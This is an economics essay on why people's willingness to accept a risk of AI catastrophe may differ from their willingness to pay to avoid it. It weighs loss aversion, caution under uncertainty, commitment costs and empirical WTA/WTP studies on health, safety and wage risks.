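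Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how competition determines the risk that firms take on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They do not ask about willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA). In their model, firms in a large enough market race for AGI even though they expect to be worse off if they get it. The world may therefore end up with a level of risk that nobody would have chosen, whatever their WTP or WTA.

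### One planner, both questions

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate both willingness to accept and willingness to pay for a "benevolent social planner" who chooses for humanity. In their main scenario, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% immediate risk of extinction to get this growth. If AI is coming anyway with a 10% risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk.

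Both answers sound extremely cautious, but the 0.28% assumes a risk aversion of 1.5 and the 87.5% assumes logarithmic utility. A planner with logarithmic utility looks very careful on the give-up question but reckless on the take-on question, accepting a risk of up to 45% to get the AI future.

The planner is willing to give up 87.5% of consumption because AI is about to make everyone rich, which is an income effect. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people left with an eighth of what they would otherwise have are always about seven years behind. They would be very poor at first, but they would return to today's living standards after about seven years and be extremely rich a few decades later.

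The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on a different assumption. With a risk aversion of 1.5, wellbeing has a ceiling, and Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today are already within half a percent of it, so AI can add almost nothing. The same figures make a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with the 6 times that Jones derived from the VSL. Changing only that value to 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

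As in the worked example, curvature matters much more for how much risk to take on than for how much to spend on safety. In the 2023 model, Jones found that raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 to 3 cuts the total risk society should run from 33% to 4% to 2%. In the 2025 model, the same changes lower the best spending share from 18% to 15.8% to 14%, if the VSL stays at $10 million. Only the 15.8% is in the paper, and the other two shares come from solving its equation again. People who pay for safety stay fairly close to their present consumption, where there is evidence about what they value. Taking on the risk could bring them 55 times as much consumption, and there is no such evidence at that level because nobody has lived with it.

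The evidence on curvature does not clearly favor caution. Lashkari points to studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by between 0.5% and 1%. That implies a risk aversion of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value in Jones's models, while Growiec and Prettner cite other research that supports values above 1. When risk aversion is below 1, as in Lashkari's range, the value of a year of life falls relative to consumption as people get richer. At 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, it would never reach 10, the threshold for stopping under the 2023 rule, so society would keep running the AI even though extinction would eventually be almost certain. Hardly anyone would accept that advice, which is a further reason not to infer curvature from differences in income today.

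## Why the starting point changes the answer

A person might accept at most a 4% risk of catastrophe to get the benefits of AI, yet keep them at a 15% risk once she has them. Standard economic theory can't explain this. Loss aversion could, and at its usual size it would make the risk at which she would give up the benefits about four times the risk she would accept to get them. But the evidence that loss aversion causes the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay is weaker than economists long assumed. For an unfamiliar risk like AI, uncertainty about what the trade is worth may matter more.

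### One reference point for benefits, another for risk

Viscusi and Huber begin with an ordinary model, in which a person weighs money against a chance of illness. They then give extra weight to any change from her reference point for cost and any change from her reference point for risk. These weights multiply the amount of money that she treats as equal to a given change in risk by

(1 + λ) / (1 + μ)

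Here λ is the extra weight on a change in risk, and μ is the extra weight on a change in cost. Each is larger for an increase than for a decrease. If both are zero, the factor is 1 and the ordinary model applies. A high λ makes safety worth more money, while a high μ makes it worth less because giving up money matters more.

The factor is highest for willingness to accept (WTA), where risk rises and cost falls, and lowest for willingness to pay (WTP), where risk falls and cost rises. For AI, the cost is lost benefits, and μ is larger when a person gives up benefits than when she gains them.

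### Losses that count double

In the earlier worked example, AI doubles consumption and the break-even risk is 7.7% for both questions. If losses count double and gains count at face value, the factor in the take-on question is 2/1, or 2, because the added risk is a loss and the benefits are a gain. In the give-up question it is 1/2, because the benefits are a loss and the reduced risk is a gain.

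The more she values safety, the less risk she will accept, so her answer is 7.7% divided by the factor:

- Without the benefits, she accepts a risk of at most 3.8%.
- With the benefits, she keeps them up to a risk of 15.4%.

At any risk between those two figures, she prefers whatever course the world is already on. Her answers differ by a factor of four, which is the square of the loss weight, because each reference point contributes a factor of two. If only the benefits had a reference point, she would answer 7.7% and 15.4%. If only the risk had one, she would answer 3.8% and 7.7%. (It makes no difference whether losses count double or gains count half. Viscusi and Huber could not tell these apart either, since their data reveal only ratios.)

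This illustration depends on several assumptions besides the bounded formula from the worked example. It assumes that the loss weight is the same for consumption and for the risk of extinction, that the person's reference point is the course her world is already on, including its risk, and that she values the benefits and the risk separately and then adds them up. Adding separate values is reasonable for the stomach illness in Viscusi and Huber's survey, which they chose because it does not change what money is worth to the patient. It is less reasonable for extinction, which would take away the benefits too. If she counts the benefits only in the futures where she survives, her answers become 4.0% and 14.3%.

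The assumption about her reference point matters more. If engineers discover a danger in a system that people believed to be safe, the reference point is the benefits without the risk. Giving up the benefits and accepting the risk are then both losses, so the weights cancel and the break-even risk returns to 7.7%. It is also 7.7% when people choose between more benefits and less risk, since both are gains.

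But Viscusi and Huber had to modify their model because a rise in risk carried extra weight only when costs were falling. If the same is true of AI, people who discover a danger in a system they already use would give double weight to the benefits they would lose by stopping, but only single weight to the new risk, so they would keep using it up to a risk of 15.4%.

### How large is loss aversion?

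The most cited estimate of the loss weight, 2.25, comes from 25 graduate students who answered Tversky and Kahneman's hypothetical questions about gambles in 1992. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97. About 94% of the estimates were above 1. The version published in 2024, summarized on the blog Healthcare Economist, gives an adjusted mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102.

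Earlier reviews found smaller values. One reanalyzed data from gambles with both gains and losses and put the average at 1.31. Another, on consumers' choices between brands, put it between 1.49 and 1.73.

The table applies some of these weights to the break-even risk of 7.7%. (In Viscusi and Huber's notation, a loss weight of 2 means that 1 + λ is twice as large for a loss as for a gain.)

| Loss weight | Source | Take-on answer | Give-up answer | Ratio |
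|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | Earlier review of gambles | 5.9% | 10.1% | 1.7 |
| 1.69 | Brown and colleagues, median | 4.6% | 13.0% | 2.9 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues, adjusted mean | 3.9% | 15.0% | 3.8 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 3.4% | 17.3% | 5.1 |
| 3.16 | Needed for a tenfold gap | 2.4% | 24.3% | 10 |

Average loss aversion is therefore too weak to explain why someone would answer 5% to the give-up question and 0.5% to the take-on question. Losses would have to count ten times as much as gains to explain the hundredfold gap at the top of Thaler's range.

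Brown and colleagues left out studies that measured only WTA and WTP, because their researchers had not set out to estimate loss aversion. This makes the average estimate of loss aversion more useful here, since it does not come from the same WTA-WTP gaps it might explain. But the average covers gambles, shopping and investments, and nobody knows whether people weigh a chance of extinction the same way.

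If loss aversion is the whole explanation, unfamiliarity and irreversibility should not matter in themselves. The ratio between the two answers would be the square of the loss weight whether or not the risk was well understood. More information about AI might change both answers, but it would not change the ratio between them.

### Do loss-averse people show a larger gap?

If loss aversion causes the gap, the people who are most averse to losses should have the largest gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023) with 4,000 American adults, who bought and sold lottery tickets for real rewards. One ticket gave a 50% chance of about $10. Participants also chose among gambles that could lose them money, which gave three separate measures of loss aversion.

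On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying. This gap was almost unrelated to two of the measures of loss aversion. On the third, more loss-averse people tended to have smaller gaps. Only about half of the sample was loss averse, although 58% asked for more to sell a ticket than they would pay for one.

An earlier study of Brown University students did find the expected positive relationship, as did a German study that used a physical object. Chapman and colleagues found hints of it among people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test, which may explain the result for the students. Still, the lack of a relationship in the general population is a serious problem for the usual explanation. Chapman and colleagues used lottery tickets so that money would be at stake in both tasks, which gave loss aversion the best chance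 of showing up.

They also found a correlation of only about −0.1 between WTA and WTP across people. Someone who would pay a lot for a ticket was no more likely than anyone else to ask a lot for it. This is odd under most theories. If people differ mainly in how much they like lotteries, those who pay more should also ask for more, whereas if they differ mainly in loss aversion, those who ask for more should pay less. Together, the two effects could produce a correlation this close to zero only if they cancelled almost exactly.

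By the same reasoning, people who differ only in how much they value AI's benefits will give take-on and give-up answers that rise and fall together. But if they differ only in loss weight, the answers will move in opposite directions, because a heavier weight lowers the take-on answer and raises the give-up answer. If answers about AI are as unrelated as those for lottery tickets, one of a person's answers would be almost no help in predicting the other. A researcher who had asked only the give-up question could not then divide each answer by four to work out who would accept a given risk on the take-on question.

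### Caution about an uncertain trade

*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) explains the gap without giving losses any extra weight. In its model, a person is unsure what a good is worth to her and judges each possible trade by the valuation that makes it look worst. If she thinks a mug might be worth $1 or $2, she will pay at most $1 for it, because it may be worth only that, and will ask at least $2 to sell it, because it may be worth that much.

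Such a person would leave her current course only if the change looked good under every valuation she considers plausible. Suppose she can't decide between the bounded and logarithmic formulas, whose break-even risks are 7.7% and 10.4%. She would accept a risk of at most 7.7% to gain AI's benefits, but once she had them, she would give them up only if the risk exceeded 10.4%.

That gap is small because the two formulas nearly agree when AI only doubles consumption. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions differ much more, giving acceptable risks from 0.28% to 45% for the same AI future. A cautious person who found both ends plausible would accept a risk of at most 0.28% to gain AI, but if she already had AI, she would keep it at risks up to 45%. Her two answers would differ by a factor of about 160, even without loss aversion.

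Caution predicts a very large gap for AI, because people have no experience of the benefits and little idea of how to compare them with extinction. It fits the evidence on other goods fairly well. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that the gap tends to be larger for goods that people rarely trade, and often shrinks when people get information about a good's value. Caution is also consistent with the American surveys, in which the gap and loss aversion were unrelated.

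In their account, hearing a moderate figure narrows the range of valuations a person takes seriously, but hearing an extreme one can widen it. For example, learning that most people would accept a 5% risk might bring someone's two answers closer together, while learning that most would accept a 90% risk might push them apart.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their model as rigorously as theories based on loss aversion. The model also can't reproduce the familiar pattern of people gambling on small chances of a large gain but insuring against small chances of a large loss. This limitation matters here because an AI catastrophe may be an unlikely but enormous loss.

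### Waiting to learn more

Someone who refuses a trade today may only want more time. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Willingness-to-Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment*, give the example of an art buyer whose friend, a dealer, can inspect a painting in two weeks. If she buys it now she loses the chance to hear the friend's opinion, so she will pay less than she expects the painting to be worth. A seller in the same position would ask for more. Zhao and Kling call these adjustments commitment costs:

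WTP = (WTP without waiting) − (buyer's commitment cost)

WTA = (WTA without waiting) + (seller's commitment cost)

The costs are larger when people are patient, when they expect to learn a lot and when a trade is hard to reverse. All three conditions could apply to AI. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of extinction. The average risk is 5%, so the person whose break-even risk is 7.7% would accept the system if she had to choose now or never.

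Now suppose that one year of testing would show which kind of system it is, and that the delay would cost 3% of the benefits. On the scale of the worked example, accepting today is worth 0.175 more than the plain future:

0.95 × 6.5 − 6 = 0.175

If she waits, she will accept only if the system proves safe, which happens half the time and is worth 0.5 less the cost of delay:

½ × 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.2425

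She should wait. If the system is equally likely to carry no risk or twice the average risk, the highest average risk she would accept today is about 4%. That is almost the same as the 3.8% in the example where losses count double, but she has no loss aversion and is waiting because she can learn more about the risk.

Unlike loss aversion, the option to wait does not automatically create a gap between the two answers. If the world is on course for the AI future and people can pause it for a year, they have the same options as before, so 4% is the answer to both questions. A gap appears if people see refusing AI as temporary but giving it up as permanent. Someone who believes she must either face the risk now or give up AI forever would again answer 7.7% to the give-up question. Her answer could be even higher if giving up AI were permanent but the danger were years away, because she could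 then keep the benefits while she learned more.

Extinction is irreversible, so this explanation predicts a low answer to the take-on question. Its prediction for the give-up question depends on whether people think they could restart AI later. Zhao and Kling describe a similar asymmetry in health. Exposure to a carcinogen may be very hard to undo, but people can easily go back to unhealthy habits after paying for better health.

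Kling, List and Zhao (2010), in *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tested the idea at a sports card show, where 90 people bid for or offered to sell a baseball card with a book value of about $12. People asked for more when they thought the card would be hard to buy back, and for less when they thought it would be hard to sell later. In the simplest version of the theory, WTA and WTP should still be equal, because reversing a sale and delaying a purchase both mean buying the card later. But buyers expected more difficulty selling the card in future than sellers did, which could explain a gap. This difference in beliefs was smaller among people with more trading experience. Nobody can gain similar experience by ending an AI transition and starting it again.

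Uncertainty and loss aversion may also combine to widen the gap between selling and buying prices. In *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, Neilson, McKee and Berrens (2007) consider a coupon whose value is still unknown when people trade it. If it could be worth anything from $0 to $10 with equal probability, and losses count double, their formulas give a selling price of $5.86 and a buying price of $4.14. If the coupon is certain to be worth $5, both prices are $5. In their experiment, the gap generally grew as the value became more uncertain, and it shrank when people could pay a fee to reverse the trade after learning the value. People cannot reverse the trade after a catastrophe, so the gap for AI risk should be closer to the one found without that option. But Neilson and colleagues found that one loss weight could not explain behavior across all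 their treatments, so the size of the gap is hard to predict from theory.

### Misunderstood questions and the order of reasons

Some of the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay may come from haggling habits rather than from what people value. In a typical experiment, a seller names her lowest price and the experimenter then draws a random price. If the random price is higher than hers, she sells at the random price. Her best strategy is to state her true minimum, but someone used to haggling may ask for more.

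Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"*, designed their procedures to remove misunderstandings like this, and the gap for mugs disappeared. But Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reported that unpublished data from the same study showed a persistent gap for lottery tickets. They then ran new experiments and again found no gap for mugs and a clear one for lotteries. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result and failed.

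If misunderstanding causes the gap, clear instructions and practice should make willingness to pay and willingness to accept converge for AI, however unfamiliar or irreversible the risk. Respondents could easily misunderstand the questions, because they have to imagine two futures and compare small probabilities. But an AI future with a chance of catastrophe is more like a lottery ticket than a mug, and careful procedures did not close the gap for lotteries. Respondents also can't practice with real consequences.

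Another explanation is query theory, which the psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007. It holds that people work out a price by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the order matters. Sellers first think of reasons to keep the good, while buyers first think of reasons to keep their money. People think of more reasons on the side they consider first, and those reasons make later ones harder to recall. When the researchers had people consider the opposite reasons first, the gap shrank or disappeared.

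With AI, someone answering the take-on question would probably think first of extinction, while someone answering the give-up question would think first of the cures she would lose. The effect should be strong for an unfamiliar risk because few people have a ready answer. Irreversibility would be only one reason among others, and it would have more influence if it came to mind early.

The easiest explanation to test is that the gap comes from what people happen to think of first. A survey could have half of its respondents list the benefits of AI before saying how much they would demand to take on a risk, and half list the dangers before saying how much they would give up to avoid it. If the answers moved much closer together, this explanation would account for a large part of the gap. A person who demands ten times as much to take on a risk as they would give up to avoid it would then not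 necessarily object to it ten times as strongly.

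## Measured gaps for health and safety risks

People ask for about five to ten times as much to accept a health or safety risk as they would pay to remove it, according to two reviews. The ratio is closer to two for routine healthcare, and workers who change jobs show no clear gap. Nearly all of this research deals with small, private risks, so nobody can simply apply one of these averages to an AI catastrophe. But the reasons the averages differ give some idea of how large the gap for AI might be.

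### How reviewers calculate the gap

The same answers can give several correct ratios of WTA to WTP, depending on how they are averaged. Suppose Ann would pay $10 to remove a risk and wants $20 to accept it, while Bob would pay $1 and also wants $20. Their individual ratios are 2 and 20, which average 11. Their average WTA is $20 and their average WTP is $5.50, so the ratio of the averages is 3.6. Averaging the logarithms of the two individual ratios and converting back gives 6.3.

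Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, used the ratio of averages, dividing mean WTA by mean WTP for each of 201 experiments. They then averaged these ratios, giving more weight to experiments with more people and less to those from studies that ran many experiments. The result was 7.2, the sevenfold gap mentioned earlier. The median was only 2.6, so a typical experiment found a much smaller gap. One ratio reached 113, and they left out another of 2,858, which came from the first round of bidding over salmonella in the lunch experiment by Shogren and colleagues.

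The average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was 10.1 for health and safety, 10.4 for public and other non-market goods, 2.9 for ordinary private goods, and 2.1 for lottery tickets.

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found smaller WTA/WTP ratios of 3.3 overall, 5.1 for health and safety, and 6.2 for the environment. They analyzed the logarithm of each experiment's ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme results. For example, the ordinary average of 2 and 200 is 101, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 20. Newer studies also tend to find smaller gaps, and changes in study type explain only part of that trend.

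For healthcare, the ratio of WTA to WTP is about 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.3. This estimate uses the logarithm of each person's ratio and covers 2,661 people in six studies, most of which dealt with informal care or visits to a family doctor or nurse. It leaves out another 445 people who gave zero as their WTP, their WTA or both, because zero has no logarithm. Most of them would pay nothing, so any of these who still wanted compensation had the largest possible gap. Replacing each zero with a small positive amount makes the estimated ratio much larger, and smaller amounts raise it more. Nobody knows how many of these people placed no value on the care and how many were objecting to the question.

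Some estimates also leave out people who refuse the trade altogether. Horowitz and McConnell excluded a 1985 survey on safety because 81% of its respondents said they would never accept the trade. Some of the studies they kept had already discarded such answers, so the WTA in those studies is a minimum.

### When a small risk gets slightly larger

Refusals were also common in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987), a study based on interviews with more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers had each shopper examine a fictitious brand of insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner with a realistic label. They then asked the shopper to imagine using a bottle of insecticide that cost $10, or a bottle of cleaner that cost $2, with two kinds of injury each occurring 15 times per 10,000 bottles. For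 households with children under five, one of these injuries was child poisoning. Other injuries in the study included eye burns and lung damage from gas.

Shoppers said how much more they would pay for a product that reduced both risks by 5 in 10,000, and what discount they would need if both risks rose by 1 in 10,000. If even a free bottle was not enough, the interviewer asked how much the shopper would have to be paid to use it. Between 62% and 77% still refused the product. In an earlier trial with an increase of 5 in 10,000, almost everyone refused.

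| Product and household | Refused at any price | WTP per 1 in 10,000 | WTA per 1 in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 77% | $0.21 | $2.86 | 14 |
| Insecticide, young children | 68% | $0.37 | $3.19 | 9 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | 62% | $0.13 | $5.52 | 42 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | 74% | $0.20 | $1.28 | 6 |

Viscusi and colleagues discuss the ratios of 9 and 6, and the other two follow from the same data. Each figure in the WTP column is the payment for a reduction of 5 in 10,000, divided by five. This probably understates WTP for the first 1 in 10,000, because people paid less for later reductions than for earlier ones. But even if the first 1 in 10,000 accounted for the whole payment, WTA would still be 1.3 to 8.5 times WTP across the four groups. A larger bias understates the gap, because the WTP column averages everyone's answers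 while the WTA column includes only the minority who would name a price.

Shoppers would also pay extra to remove a risk completely. Those without young children would pay $1.04 for the first reduction of 5 in 10,000 in the insecticide risks, another $0.34 for the second, and $2.41 for the third, which left no risk. A give-up question about AI usually offers to eliminate the risk of catastrophe, so people might value that more too. They would then give up AI's benefits at a lower risk than they otherwise would, which would narrow the gap. But the take-on question introduces a risk where there was none, and people might demand equally large extra benefits to accept it. The shoppers were asked about an increase from 15 to 16 in 10,000, so their answers don't show whether people would.

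### Why cost mattered more than risk for tap water

The insecticide study can't show whether people disliked the extra risk or were unimpressed by the discount. Viscusi and Huber addressed this problem by using four combinations of cost and risk, with each of their 4,745 respondents answering for only one. The table shows the value respondents placed on a 1-in-1,000 change in the yearly risk of stomach illness.

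| Change from the starting point | People | Raw mean | Estimated mean | Estimated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost up, risk down (WTP) | 1,677 | $8.30 | $12.50 | $4.10 |
| Both up | 1,057 | $8.25 | $12.52 | $4.12 |
| Both down | 914 | $13.13 | $22.80 | $7.75 |
| Cost down, risk up (WTA) | 1,097 | $17.38 | $57.10 | $19.03 |

WTA is about twice WTP in the raw means and 4.6 times WTP in the estimated means. Some respondents still preferred the safer water at the last question, so their true value could be far above the highest amount offered. The raw mean counts them at that amount, while the estimated mean uses a statistical model to allow for higher values. The larger ratio therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions about these respondents.

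The rows for WTA and "both up" show the effect of cost. Risk rises in both, but people value safety at $57.10 when their bill is falling and only $12.52 when it is rising. The direction of risk has less effect. When the bill is rising, people value safety almost equally whether risk rises ($12.52) or falls ($12.50). When the bill is falling, they value it at $57.10 if risk rises and $22.80 if it falls.

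Cost therefore matters more, but risk also has a substantial effect. Cost's share of the $44.60 gap depends on whether cost or risk is reversed first. Starting from WTP, reversing cost first adds $10.30, while reversing it after risk adds $44.58. The average is about $27, or a little over 60% of the gap.

Standard theory can't explain much of this gap. The largest change in any bill was $120 a year, or 0.2% of average household income, and Viscusi and Huber estimate that an income change of that size would alter people's valuations by less than a penny. Tap water also has good substitutes, such as filtered or bottled water.

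If AI is similar, people might give a low answer to the take-on question mainly because they put little value on benefits they have never had. A researcher could test this by describing the benefits more vividly. But Viscusi and Huber deliberately chose a nonfatal illness that lasts about a week, and fear of a new risk could easily matter more when the risk is extinction.

### What people regard as normal

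The tap-water survey used people's current risk as the reference point. People might instead judge a change against the risk they regard as normal, even after their actual risk has moved away from it. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* (Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong, 2012) reports an experiment on this by Zong and Knetsch, in which 135 students at a Chinese university valued a change in the chance of having a bicycle stolen on campus. The risk was either 5% or 15%, and each question described one of these as the long-standing level. Each student answered only one question.

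| Long-standing risk | What the student valued | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Paying for a reduction to 5% (WTP) | ¥20.19 | ¥12 |
| 15% | Paying to avoid a return from 5% to 15% (WTP) | ¥16.53 | ¥11 |
| 5% | Accepting an increase to 15% (WTA) | ¥41.59 | ¥30 |
| 5% | Going without a return from 15% to 5% (WTA) | ¥46.49 | ¥30 |

Whether the risk was about to rise or fall made little difference. Students who thought of a 15% risk as normal valued a reduction from 15% to 5% at ¥20, while those who thought of 5% as normal valued the same reduction at ¥46. Knetsch and colleagues conclude that people can keep treating a danger as a loss after it has arrived, in which case removing it restores what they had before. On this view, someone who thinks of a world without AI risk as normal could value safety highly even if the risk already exists.

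The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because every student who had to pay had a normal risk of 15% and every student who would receive money had a normal risk of 5%. Students may have asked for more than they would pay, whatever risk they thought of as normal.

The tap-water survey gives some support to Knetsch and colleagues, though. In both studies, people would pay about as much to gain safety as to avoid losing it. But the students wanted slightly more money to go without a reduction in risk than to accept an increase, while the tap-water respondents wanted $22.80 to go without a reduction and $57.10 to accept an increase. A likely reason is that the students were giving up a return to a level of safety they had long been used to, whereas the tap-water respondents had never had the safer water.

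The students' WTA was only about 2.4 times their WTP, which may be unusually low. Horowitz and McConnell found that students show smaller gaps than other people, except for ordinary goods. *Protest treatment and its impact on the WTP and WTA estimates* describes a British survey with a much larger gap for similar crimes. Its estimates of average WTP for halving the risk range from £38 to £220, and its WTA estimates from £351 to £2,175. WTA is about 9 or 10 times WTP whether the two low figures or the two high ones are compared. The ranges are wide partly because the researchers tried several ways of handling protest answers, which were more common among people asked for their WTA.

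### Workers who change jobs

Workers make real decisions about fatal risks when they change jobs. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, followed 2,036 American men between 1993 and 2001. They matched each man's industry and occupation to official records of deaths at work, which averaged about 6 per 100,000 workers a year. The change in a man's pay indicated his WTA if he moved to a more dangerous job and his WTP if he moved to a safer one. About half of the job changers moved to safer work, and nearly as many moved to more dangerous work.

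In the preferred model, the change in pay for a given change in risk was about a sixth larger for men who moved to more dangerous jobs. The difference was not statistically significant. Other versions of the analysis give quite different results:

| Model and measure of risk | VSL from moves to riskier jobs (WTA) | VSL from moves to safer jobs (WTP) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, one year of deaths | $8.3 million | $6.8 million |
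| Preferred model, three-year average | $7.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Simpler model, one year of deaths | $9.6 million | $4.9 million |
| Simpler model, three-year average | $9.1 million | $8.4 million |

The paper's title overstates its findings. WTA is twice WTP in one version and about half of WTP in another. In the preferred model with one year of deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio extends to 3.4, and some of the simpler versions don't rule out a ratio of 5 or 6. The evidence counts against a tenfold gap in this setting, but a ratio of 2 or 3 remains possible.

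Job choice also affects the comparison. A man who takes a dangerous job may be getting more than the minimum he would have accepted, and one who moves to a safer job may be giving up less than the maximum he would have paid. Both effects make the measured gap too large for the men who moved. But men who would demand an enormous raise to risk their lives don't take dangerous jobs, so their WTA never appears in the data, and average WTA among all workers could be much higher.

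### Is the VSL from wages a WTP or a WTA figure?

American agencies rely mainly on wage studies for the VSL, so it matters whether these studies measure WTP or WTA. As Kniesner and colleagues point out, if the usual VSL of $7 million (in 2000 dollars) were a WTA figure and the sevenfold gap applied, the corresponding WTP would be only $1 million. Jones's simple estimate that the United States should spend 1.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk assumes a VSL of $10 million, and would likewise fall to about 0.25% if the VSL were one-seventh as large.

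*The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) presents the usual view that a VSL from market choices measures what people would pay for safety. Knetsch and colleagues argue that it is closer to willingness to accept, because workers are receiving compensation for danger. They consider this an advantage because they think people see an early death as a loss from their normal state.

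Each view fits some workers. A roofer who takes an office job at lower pay is buying safety, while an office worker who becomes a roofer is selling it. Most wage studies compare pay across many jobs without following individuals between jobs, so they can't separate buyers from sellers and instead estimate an average market rate. This hardly matters if workers' WTP and WTA are close, but if the gap is large, the VSL from wages could be well above WTP or well below WTA.

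Some critics doubt that wages reveal either. Peter Dorman and Les Boden, in *Risk without reward* (2023), call the idea that workers receive higher pay for dangerous jobs a myth. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post that draws on Dorman's work, criticizes a *New York Times* article for presenting the idea as an established finding. Kniesner and colleagues' data give the critics some support. Among men who stayed in the same job, the estimated VSL was negative or statistically insignificant. But these men's risk changed much less, so any effect on their pay would have been hard to detect.

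### What narrows the gap

Kniesner and colleagues suggest that the gap they found is small because workers know what they are trading. Workers change jobs several times, see the conditions for themselves and can move to safer or riskier jobs. If this is right, practice and familiarity should also narrow the gap elsewhere.

Early evidence on whether repetition narrows the gap was mixed. Horowitz and McConnell found the clearest effect in experiments by Shogren and colleagues, where the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay fell between the first and middle rounds for both mugs and contaminated sandwiches, though the gap for the sandwiches never closed. In a later experiment, Shogren's group found that repetition narrowed the gap in an auction where people bid against each other, but not when the experimenter drew a random price. Other researchers found no narrowing. Tunçel and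 Hammitt, reviewing the evidence 15 years later, concluded that the gap is smaller when people have valued the good in real markets or in repeated trials.

Knetsch and colleagues are not convinced that experience is why regular traders show no gap. They argue that these traders regard goods as stock to sell and so don't feel a sale as a loss. They also cite research on leading professional golfers, who putt more accurately when a miss would put them over par on a hole than when a successful putt would put them under par. This is good evidence that practice does not remove loss aversion. But as the surveys of lottery tickets showed, loss aversion and the gap between WTA and WTP don't always occur together.

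Familiarity may also help explain the low ratio for healthcare. Many of the people in those studies were giving or receiving the care they were asked to value. Many also stated both their willingness to pay and their willingness to accept in the same survey, so they could use one answer as a guide to the other. The amounts of care were also small, such as an hour of help at home or one appointment.

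Using real money does not reliably narrow the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between real and hypothetical trades, and Tunçel and Hammitt agree that hypothetical questions do not fully explain the gap. This is somewhat reassuring for research on AI, where every question about catastrophe has to be hypothetical. Methods that make honesty the best strategy were associated with larger gaps in Horowitz and McConnell's review but smaller gaps in Tunçel and Hammitt's.

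### What carries over to an AI catastrophe

The direction of the gap is the safest finding to apply to AI. More than 90% of the experiments in Horowitz and McConnell's review found a higher WTA than WTP, across goods as different as chocolate and nuclear waste sites. People would therefore probably accept less risk to gain AI's benefits than to keep them.

The small gap among workers is a poor guide to the size of the gap for AI catastrophe, even though theirs is the only one of the four detailed studies that is about death. A 1% risk of catastrophe is about 160 times the yearly risk those men faced, and nobody has past experience of such a catastrophe to learn from. People may think more carefully when their lives are at stake, which would narrow the gap for AI too. But Kniesner and colleagues cite survey evidence that the gap is smaller for more minor health effects, which suggests that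 high stakes alone don't close it.

A shared risk also differs from a job because cautious people can't avoid it. The people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs, for wages they accept. With AI, the people who would demand the most compensation face the same catastrophe as everyone else. An average for AI has to include them, so it should show a larger gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay than wages do.

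It is less clear whether sharing a risk widens the gap in other ways. The average ratio for public and non-market goods is high, but it was only 4.1 in the four experiments on siting facilities such as nuclear waste repositories. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that residents may have felt they had a real say in the decision. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Value of Risk Changes* (2022, a reprint of a 1987 article), Smith and Desvousges found that how much suburban Boston households valued changes in their exposure to hazardous waste depended partly on whether they felt entitled to safety. Two people who fear AI equally might therefore give different answers if only one thinks developers need the public's consent.

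None of the four studies tested the effect of irreversibility. The shoppers could change brands, the water company could restore the old treatment, and the workers could change jobs again. The nearest evidence is still the coupon experiment by Neilson and colleagues, where the stakes were far smaller than extinction.

As a rough estimate, applying the healthcare ratio of 1.9 to the earlier break-even risk of 7.7% implies that people would accept a risk of about 6% to get AI's benefits and tolerate about 10% to keep them, if the gap is evenly divided between the two questions. Tunçel and Hammitt's ratio of 5.1 for health and safety implies 3% and 17%, and Horowitz and McConnell's ratio of 10.1 implies 2% and 24%. These estimates assume that a ratio measured in money also holds when people answer in percentages of risk, though no one in these studies answered that way. They also leave out most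 of the people who would refuse at any price, and such people were the majority in the household chemicals study.

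## People who refuse to trade at any price

Some people would refuse any risk of catastrophe, whatever AI offered them in return. These refusals are easy to miss when a survey asks what people would give up to avoid the risk, and obvious when it asks what they would want in return for taking it on, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. The way researchers count refusals can change the public's apparent tolerance for AI risk severalfold, although a refusal does not always mean that someone puts an infinite value on safety.

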